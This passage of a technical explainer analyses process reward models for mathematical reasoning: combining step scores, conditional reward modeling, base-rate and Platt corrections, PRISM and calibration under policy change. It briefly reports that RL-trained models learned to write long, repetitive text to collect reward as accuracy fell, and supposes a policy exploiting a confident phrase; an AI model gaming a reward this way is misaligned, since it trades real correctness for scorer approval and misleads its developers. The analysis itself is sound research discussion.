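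Developers can also combine scores across solutions by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. In Wang and colleagues' tests on solutions from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, voting raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 48.1% but lowered it on GSM8K from 93.3% to 92.5%. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) also got better results from voting than from picking the solution with the highest minimum. Solutions with the same answer are right or wrong together, so the total of their scores is not the probability that the answer is right. For example, ten solutions that score 0.3 each have a total of 3.

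### Training with the rule built in

A developer can also apply the rule for combining step scores inside the loss. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* to train step scores from outcome labels alone. Their head outputs p_t, the probability that the first t steps contain an error. A solution is wrong if any step is wrong, so they first used the highest p_t as the prediction for the whole solution. This is the minimum rule, applied to probabilities of error instead of correctness. The model soon became an outcome reward model, with a meaningful score only at the last step.

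They replaced the maximum with a weighted mean and applied BCE to the result:

p̂ = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) / Σ_j e^(p_j/α).

p̂ is close to the maximum error probability when α is small and close to the mean when α is large. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, p̂ is 0.87 with α = 0.2 and 0.54 with α = 1.

Jia and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about the data, that the true step labels minimize the expected loss if α is small enough. But they used α = 1 in their main experiments. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong only at the last step, and the head correctly outputs nine zeros and a one. Then p̂ is only 0.23 and the loss is 1.46, so training raises the error scores of the nine correct steps. With α = 0.2, p̂ is 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. The scores from the main experiments are therefore unlikely to be good probabilities.

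They were still useful for finding errors and ranking solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.1 for the next best method and 27.8 for training on hard continuation labels. Its average accuracy at choosing MATH-500 solutions was 55.2%, one percentage point above the next best method. The ProcessBench comparison slightly favours the method because Jia and colleagues chose α using one of the benchmark's four parts.

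### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use the product both to train a model and to score solutions with it. They call the method conditional reward modeling (CRM). It assumes that a solution fails by entering a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer. The head outputs h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The probability of getting through the first t steps safely is

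S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t)).

A solution that never enters a wrong state ends correctly by definition, so S(T) at the final step T is also the probability of a right answer. The probability that the first wrong state occurs at step z is p(z) = h(z) · S(z − 1).

The loss for a correct solution is −ln S(T). For a wrong one, it is −ln(1 − S(T)) − ln p(z), which trains the head to predict both that the solution fails and where it fails. Solution B to the pencil problem has its first error at step 2. Suppose the head outputs h = 0.05, 0.60 and 0.30 for its steps. Then S(T) = 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.266 and p(2) = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the loss is 0.309 + 0.562 = 0.871.

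Much of this is ordinary per-step training in different notation. If the step score is 1 − h(t), then −ln S(T) is the summed BCE for a solution with every step labelled 1, and −ln p(z) is the summed BCE for a solution labelled up to and including its first error. The only new term is −ln(1 − S(T)).

That term makes the scores too low. A solution with a wrong state at step z is certain to be wrong, so the term counts the outcome a second time, and only for wrong solutions. If a share q of the solutions that the head can't tell apart are right, the loss is lowest at

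S(T) = q / (2 − q).

The value is 0.33 when half are right and 0.67 when 80% are. The formula rises with q, so the scores stay in the same order. Using the extra term only for wrong solutions with no known z would remove the bias.

In the middle of a solution, S(t) differs from the prefix value. Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe S(t) as the likelihood of eventually reaching the right answer, but it doesn't account for possible errors in later steps. If each of ten steps has a 10% risk of error, S(5) is 0.59, while the chance of finishing correctly is 0.35. Before the first step, S is 1 for every problem, regardless of difficulty.

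They argue that S(t) has the same meaning in every solution, so scores can be compared across problems. One of their baselines, PQM, trains only on the order of the step scores within a solution, so its loss doesn't change if a constant is added to all of them, as in pairwise training. To test comparability, they pooled the solutions to all questions and ranked them by score. Correct solutions were more concentrated near the top with CRM than with the baselines. This supports using the scores to rank solutions across problems, but it doesn't test whether the scores are calibrated.

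The next table compares reward models trained on the same Math-Shepherd data. Beam search repeatedly scores partial solutions, keeps the best few and extends each in several ways. CRM scores finished solutions with S(T) and partial ones with S(t).

| Test | ORM | PRM | PQM | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, MATH-500 | 51.6% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| Best of 128, MATH-500 | 49.2% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
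| Beam search with 100 samples, MATH-500 | 60.7% | 60.1% | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Beam search with 100 samples, Gaokao 2023 | 43.7% | 43.8% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

CRM's advantage is clearest in beam search and with many samples, but it depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model, PQM scored 41.3% and CRM 41.0% in beam search on MATH-500 with 100 samples.

The best-of-N comparison also varies both the training and the scoring rule, because the PRM and PQM baselines used the minimum instead of the product. Scoring an ordinary PRM by the product would show how much of the gain comes from CRM's training. CRM also depends on step labels. In another experiment, removing the −ln p(z) term, which left only outcome labels, lowered its best-of-128 accuracy from 56.6% to 38.2%, well below the ORM's. Restoring the term for a tenth of the available data raised accuracy to 47.6%.

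For reinforcement learning, CRM gives each step the reward ln(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to ln S(T). Zhang, Shan and colleagues derive them from reward shaping, a method of adding intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best under the original reward. That guarantee helps little when CRM is the only source of reward, because the language model then learns to maximise ln S(T) even where that score is wrong.

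Each step's reward is zero or negative, so adding steps to a solution can't raise its total reward. This may help explain why training stayed stable. With PRM or PQM rewards, the language model instead learned to write long, repetitive text that earned more reward while its accuracy fell.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.8% on MATH-500 when trained with CRM rewards and no checking of final answers, compared with 71.6% for PRM rewards and 76.2% for a reward based only on checking the answer. On the 30-problem 2024 AIME competition, it solved 13 problems with CRM, 3 with PRM and 9 with answer checking. Combining CRM with answer checking raised the MATH-500 score to 80.4% but solved only 10 AIME problems, so the AIME differences are probably noisy.

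The logarithm alone does not explain CRM's success. Using the logarithms of ordinary PRM scores as rewards, which amounts to maximising their product, gave 71.4% on MATH-500. Keeping CRM's model but using 1 − h(t) as the reward also gave 71.4%. Responses became much shorter in both cases, although the rewards were negative in the first case and positive in the second.

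## How well calibrated the scores are, and how they are corrected

A head can match the frequencies in its training data perfectly and still give wrong probabilities in use. The simplest cause is a change in the base rate, the share of positive items, between training and use. Developers often set the training base rate without meaning to. Splitting each preference pair into one positive and one negative example, as Nath and colleagues did for ToolComp, makes half of the labels positive regardless of how often the language model succeeds in practice.

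### Correcting for a different base rate

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text x is positive are

P(1 | x) / P(0 | x) = [P(x | 1) / P(x | 0)] · [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the base rate. The first factor compares how common the text is among positives and among negatives. If only the base rate changes, from π in training to π′ in use, this factor stays the same. The corrected logit is then

z′ = z − ln[π / (1 − π)] + ln[π′ / (1 − π′)].

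Suppose a developer trains a head on split pairs, so π = 0.5, and uses it where only 20% of items are positive. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Correcting for the new base rate multiplies those odds by 1/4, which makes them even, so the corrected score is 0.5.

| Score with a base rate of 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for a base rate of 20% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
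| Corrected for a base rate of 80% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.997 |

The developer has to estimate π′, but a small labelled sample is enough. With 200 labels, an estimated base rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Base rates one standard error below and above that, 17% and 23%, would correct the score of 0.8 to 0.45 and 0.54.

Class weights shift logits in the same way. Weights of w₁ on positives and w₀ on negatives add ln(w₁/w₀) to the logit that minimizes the loss, as derived earlier. Developers often use these weights to balance a rare class. If 20% of labels are positive, a weight of 4 on each positive makes the two classes count equally, but an item with a true probability of 0.5 then gets a score of 0.8. Subtracting ln 4 from the logit corrects this. Discarding three quarters of the negatives has the same effect and needs the same correction. The shift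 is exact only if the head is flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the order of individual scores, but it can change the order of solutions when a rule combines several scores. If solutions are ranked by the product of their step scores, a solution with three steps scored 0.9 each gets 0.73 and ranks above a one-step solution scored 0.70. After the correction for a 20% base rate, the products are 0.33 and 0.37, so the order reverses. The correction can also change which answer wins a weighted vote. An answer shared by three solutions scored 0.4 each has a total of 1.2 and wins against an answer from one solution scored 0.9. After the correction, the totals are 0.43 and 0.69, so the second answer wins.

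Some training sets require a separate correction constant for each question instead of a single one. Lyu and colleagues trained on one right and one wrong solution per question, which fixes the base rate at 50% for every question, even though the language model solves some questions more often than others. A score of 0.8 should become 0.94 on a question that the language model solves 80% of the time, and 0.5 on one that it solves 20% of the time.

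Selecting the training data by score causes a similar problem. Lightman and colleagues favoured high-scoring wrong solutions for PRM800K, so scores from a model trained on it need a larger correction for convincing solutions than for clumsy ones. They considered the dataset too biased toward wrong answers to train an outcome reward model on it alone. In their small-scale experiments with process reward models, though, choosing mostly convincing wrong solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions uniformly.

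### Does cross-entropy amplify an imbalance?

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are. The shares differ because a wrong solution usually begins with correct steps. If its first error is at step 4, it contributes three positive labels and one negative.

They argue that cross-entropy training amplifies this imbalance, so that process reward models give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. Their main evidence comes from PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled solution steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's published model, accepted 95% of the correct steps there but rejected only 31% of the incorrect ones. The other models they list vary widely:

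| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

BCE reproduces the imbalance in its training labels, and these rates don't show that it amplifies that imbalance. For a head with a constant term b, the gradient with respect to b is the sum of σ(z) − y over all labels. This gradient is zero at the minimum, so the average score equals the share of positive labels, which is 0.731 on PRM800K. A head that had learned nothing else would output 0.731 for every step and would be perfectly calibrated on such data. With the usual threshold of 0.5, however, it would accept every step, including the incorrect ones, so the threshold is what raises the share of positives from 73% to 100%.

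A more informative head can have the same problem. Suppose it scores 90 steps at 0.9, of which 81 are correct, and 10 steps at 0.4, of which 4 are correct. The scores match the frequencies exactly. At a threshold of 0.5, the head accepts 81 of the 85 correct steps (95%) and 9 of the 15 incorrect ones (60%), which is close to the Qwen model's result. If accepting a wrong step is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold should be 0.8. Choosing the threshold this way requires calibrated scores.

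PRM800K's imbalance is also unlikely to explain the Qwen model's errors, because Zhang and colleagues trained that model on filtered continuation labels. Those labels may be skewed too, since hard labels from eight continuations are lenient.

### Training on pairs of steps

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, fine-tunes the Qwen model with the pairwise loss. Each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. PRM800K's labels provide about 26,000 such pairs. PRISM raises the total to about 220,000 by also treating later steps from the same solution as incorrect next steps, because they would come too early. The code then discards pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and trains on the rest from the widest score gap to the narrowest.

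The share of incorrect steps accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The table shows that pairs alone account for only part of this drop. Its last column is a rough estimate of AUC, calculated from the acceptance rates of correct and incorrect steps by assuming that their scores follow normal distributions of equal width on some common scale.

| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps accepted | Implied AUC |
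|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 69.3% | 95.4% | 0.80 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 92.4% | 0.79 |
| The same, from wide to narrow gaps | 60.6% | 92.8% | 0.80 |
| Pointwise loss, with the added negatives | 67.0% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 87.3% | 0.80 |

The implied AUC barely changes, so most of the improvement looks like the effect of a stricter threshold. By the same calculation, raising the original model's threshold until it accepts 87.3% of correct steps would reduce the share of incorrect steps it accepts to about 49%. Agrawal and colleagues plot both models over a range of thresholds, and PRISM has the better trade-off, so discrimination probably improved somewhat. But on ProcessBench, the final model's F1 rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K and fell by 0.2 on MATH and 1.9 on OlympiadBench.

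Overall accuracy on PRMBench also fell. The published precision and acceptance rates imply that about 86% of the benchmark's steps are correct, so accepting every step would give 86.0% accuracy. From the same rates, the original model's accuracy works out to 86.3% and PRISM's to 82.5%. PRISM may still be the better choice when false acceptances matter more than false rejections.

Like other pairwise losses, PRISM's loss does not tie a score of 0.5 to a probability of 50%. Agrawal and colleagues consider this an advantage, because only the difference in scores matters when a policy chooses between two possible next steps. A low score also does not necessarily mean that a step is wrong, because many of the added negatives are mathematically correct but premature.

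Training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using PRISM as the reward, instead of the original reward model, raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.0% on Olympiad problems. PRISM also improved best-of-N selection and guided search on mathematics and programming problems. Those tests used weighted voting, where a shift in the absolute scores can change the answer even if the ranking of individual solutions stays the same.

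### A ceiling on best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues also prove a result about false acceptances. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects, and best-of-N returns a random accepted solution. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the share of wrong solutions accepted, and β the share of right solutions rejected. As N grows, there is almost always at least one accepted solution, so accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

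p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

With p = 0.2, α = 0.1 and β = 0, the ceiling is 71%, and more samples can't raise it. If α is zero, the ceiling is 100% for any β below 1, so false rejections only increase the number of samples needed. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritize reducing α.

The asymmetry is weaker when both errors occur. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the ceiling falls from 71% to 64%. The ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α, so a stricter threshold raises it only if it removes a larger share of the accepted wrong solutions than of the accepted right ones. Most real heads give continuous scores, and best-of-N returns the solution with the highest score. The ceiling then depends on how often the very highest-scoring solutions are right, and the false acceptance rate at 0.5 is a poor guide to that.

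### Scores compared with success rates

PRMBench tests accept-or-reject decisions, while Park, Greenewald and colleagues tested the probabilities themselves in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had six language models write eight solutions to each problem. From the end of every step, the model that wrote the solution finished it eight times, and the share of right answers served as an estimate of the prefix value. They then compared this share with the Qwen reward model's score.

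The scores were too high in most cases. Overestimates accounted for 92% of the squared error on solutions to MATH-500 problems by the small model Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows ECE before and after fine-tuning the reward model. The AIME set contains 60 harder competition problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Model that wrote the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
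|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The same reward model had nearly three times the error on Llama-3.2-1B's solutions to MATH-500 that it had on Qwen-2.5-7B's. Its input contains the problem and the steps but not the name of the model that will continue them, so it can't lower its score for a 1-billion-parameter model, which is likely to make a mistake even after a good start.

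Part of the gap arises because the Qwen model learned from hard labels, while this test compares its scores with the chance of success. Where the prefix value is 0.25, a score of 0.90 could match the average hard label and still count as an overestimate of 0.65. The results therefore show that the scores are poor estimates of the chance of success, but not that the model learned its labels badly.

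To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected success rates on 500 problems from the MATH training set and fine-tuned the head and a small set of adapters. They replaced the two-class output with three sigmoid outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The starting weights were the difference between the two old rows, so the first predictions matched the original scores. For quantile level τ, prediction r and measured success rate q, the loss is

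τ · max(0, q − r) + (1 − τ) · max(0, r − q).

At τ = 0.1, an overestimate adds nine times as much to the loss as an underestimate of the same size. The loss is lowest when 10% of the success rates are below the prediction, so the prediction is cautious. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, which would push scores to 0 or 1 if the labels were single outcomes. Using measured success rates as labels largely prevents this, except near 0 and 1. For example, if the true rate is 0.95, all eight continuations succeed 66% of the time, so the median label is 1.

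The correction helped most on AIME. Llama-3.2-1B's low ECE there (0.004) was easier to achieve because the model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems in a single attempt, so scores near zero are almost always right. On MATH-500, ECE fell by only about a tenth for the two Qwen-2.5 models.

### Deciding how many samples to draw

Calibrated success rates are useful for budgeting. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

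N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this means 2 attempts at p = 0.9, 7 at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. An overestimate of p therefore leads to too few attempts. Park and colleagues used this formula, with a limit of 64 attempts, to set each problem's budget from the score of the problem alone. The original scores were so high that almost every MATH-500 problem got a single attempt. For the corrected model, they used its 10% quantile.

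| Model, MATH-500 | One attempt | 64 attempts | Budget from original scores | Budget from corrected scores | Share of the 64 attempts used with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |

Across all six models, the corrected budgets reduced the number of attempts on MATH-500 by 36% to 77% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. On AIME, they used at least 91% of the full budget. The comparison with the original scores is between an ordinary estimate and a 10% quantile, so it doesn't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of a more cautious estimate. A reward model trained on steps may also have had little training in scoring a problem before the first step.

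The formula gives the chance that at least one of the samples is correct. The reward model still has to select a correct one, and Park and colleagues kept the original scores for that step. ReasonEval, another of their reward models, was better calibrated than the Qwen model at the start, but it ranked solutions so poorly that best-of-64 often did worse than a single attempt.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

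Fine-tuning changes the reward model. Cheaper methods keep it fixed and pass its scores through a function fitted on held-out labelled data.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. This corrects scores that are too extreme in both directions, which is usually the result of too many training epochs. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other.

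Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and outputs σ(a·z + b), which is a logistic regression with the logit z as its only input. Temperature scaling fixes b at 0, and the base-rate correction fixes a at 1.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function. It sorts the held-out items by score and, whenever a higher score has a lower success rate than its neighbour, merges the two and averages their outcomes. If five items in order of score have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third, and the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit an increasing curve of any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. With little data, it outputs unjustified probabilities of 0 and 1, as in this example. It also creates ties, so best-of-N should use the original scores.

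Histogram binning, a related method, replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. It doesn't force the outputs to rise with the score.

Suppose that solutions scored 0.9 are right 60% of the time and solutions scored 0.6 are right 20% of the time, with equally many of each.

| Method | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best temperature, T ≈ 13 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Platt scaling, a = 1, b = −1.79 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
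| Isotonic regression | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Temperature scaling fails because both scores are too high, and at best it can move them toward 0.5. Park and colleagues found this pattern on hard problems.

None of these methods can distinguish between items with the same score. If solutions scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, and the held-out data contain equally many of each, the corrected score is 0.6 for all of them, which is too low for the easy problems and too high for the hard ones. Park and colleagues give this as the reason for fine-tuning, since the adapted network can use the type of problem and the position of the step. In their tests, the simple methods often helped with weaker models, whose scores were too high almost everywhere, but usually failed when fitted on MATH and applied to AIME.

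### Two recent comparisons

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score r into two parts. If q₁ is the success rate of the model that produced the training labels and q₂ that of the model in use, then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is the reward model's error. The second is the difference between the two language models, and it would remain even if the reward model had learned its labels perfectly.

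Their method, BayesianPRM, puts 20 small heads on one network and trains them with BCE on fractional labels. Another small network weights the heads by how well each is likely to fit a given prefix. A final step multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score, and rescales the weights. If two equally weighted heads give 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted average is then 0.604, close to the lower score. This step changes the score only when the heads disagree, so if all 20 give 0.9 and the model in use succeeds 30% of the time, the score stays at 0.9. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction also cannot raise a score that is too low.

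They report average ECEs for two separate comparisons on four benchmarks of questions about images. In the left half of the table below, no method has extra labels from the model in use, while in the right half each can use a calibration set whose labels come from that model.

| No added calibration labels | ECE | With a calibration set | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 0.257 | Temperature scaling | 0.290 |
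| BetaPRM | 0.286 | Isotonic regression | 0.280 |
| DreamPRM | 0.286 | Histogram binning | 0.297 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | Park and colleagues' method | 0.187 |
| | | BayesianPRM | 0.126 |

With the same calibration data, BayesianPRM does better than the quantile method, scoring 0.126 against 0.187. BayesianPRM's other score, 0.186, comes from a different comparison and can't be set directly against the quantile method's 0.187. The three simple methods started from a model trained on 80% of the data, while the 0.257 is for a model trained on all of it, so the table is not evidence that temperature scaling made calibration worse. The problems used for calibration also came from the training collection rather than the test benchmarks, which probably explains much of the simple methods' failure.

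Qiao and colleagues chose the strength of the final step by comparing settings on the same four benchmarks, so the method may look slightly better than it is. Its effect on selection was modest. Without the calibration set, best-of-16 accuracy averaged 56.5%, against 55.0% for the standard model, although ECE was more than a quarter lower.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report a much lower ECE, 2.76%, in *WildReward*. They trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, each labelled from 1 to 4 for how satisfied the user seemed in their next message. The loss is the sum of three BCE terms, for whether the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is the expected label, which is 1 plus the sum of the three predicted probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8.

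The 2.76% measures calibration for differences between scores, not for these absolute scores. Peng and colleagues took pairs of responses from the benchmark RM-Bench, applied Platt scaling to the difference between the two scores, and measured how well the result predicted which response was better. They fitted a and b on half of the data and tested on the other half, which favoured the correction because both halves came from the same source. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data, had an ECE of 8.81%. The result is good evidence about score differences on that benchmark, but it can't be compared with the ECEs for process reward models above.

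Peng and colleagues tested absolute scores by checking whether responses with positive feedback scored higher than responses to other prompts that received negative feedback. Their model had a clearly higher AUC than several models trained on pairs. This fits the argument that pairwise training does not fix each prompt's offset, although the test data came from the same conversations and labelling procedure as their training data. About 82% of users' follow-up messages expressed no clear feedback, and training left out nearly all of these, so even a calibrated score would describe only responses that draw clear feedback.

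### When the policy changes

A correction fitted on outputs from one policy (a language model and its method of choosing outputs) is based on how often those outputs were right at each score. Using the score to choose outputs or train on them changes the policy, so the correction can then be wrong.

Best-of-N can do this without any change to the language model. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 50% of samples get a top score, and 99% of those are right. On hard problems, only 1% get a top score, and 30% of those are right. In a random sample of outputs, 98% of top-scoring solutions are right, so a developer corrects the top score to 0.98. With best-of-64, nearly every easy problem has a top-scoring solution, and so do 47% of hard ones. Selection therefore raises the share of hard problems among the top-scoring solutions the system returns, and only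 77% of those solutions are right.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect and adds others. Agrawal and colleagues use the standard formula for the policy that maximises reward with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original policy:

new probability ∝ original probability · e^(r/β).

With β = 0.1, a flawed step that scores 0.9 instead of 0.5 becomes e⁴ (about 55) times as likely relative to the alternatives. For a single problem, this formula multiplies the probability of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so the share of those outputs that are correct would stay the same.

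Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Each weight update affects many outputs at once, and some ways of getting a high score are easier to learn than others. Suppose 4% of top-scoring outputs owe their score to a confident phrase and are wrong, while the other 96% are right. If the phrase is easier to learn than the mathematics, the wrong outputs might grow to half of the top-scoring ones. The correction would still give 0.96, but only 50% would be right. The policy may also write texts unlike any in the calibration data, and no data supports the correction for those texts.

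Predicted prefix values can also be too low. In the pencil problem, a model that writes 36 − 8 = 26 recovers 10% of the time. If training then makes it check its arithmetic and recover 60% of the time, the correct score for that prefix rises from 0.10 to 0.60. The text hasn't changed, so the old head and the old correction still give 0.10. BayesianPRM's downward adjustment would make this error worse.

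The remedy is to label new outputs from the current policy and refit the correction. This takes a lot of computation for step scores. Park and colleagues' recipe uses 500 problems, eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per step, which comes to 320,000 continuations for each language model if solutions average ten steps. For whole solutions, a few hundred new outcome labels are enough to refit the two parameters of Platt scaling. The sample should include outputs that the system selects, and the labels must come from an answer check or a person, because the scores can't be used to detect their own errors.
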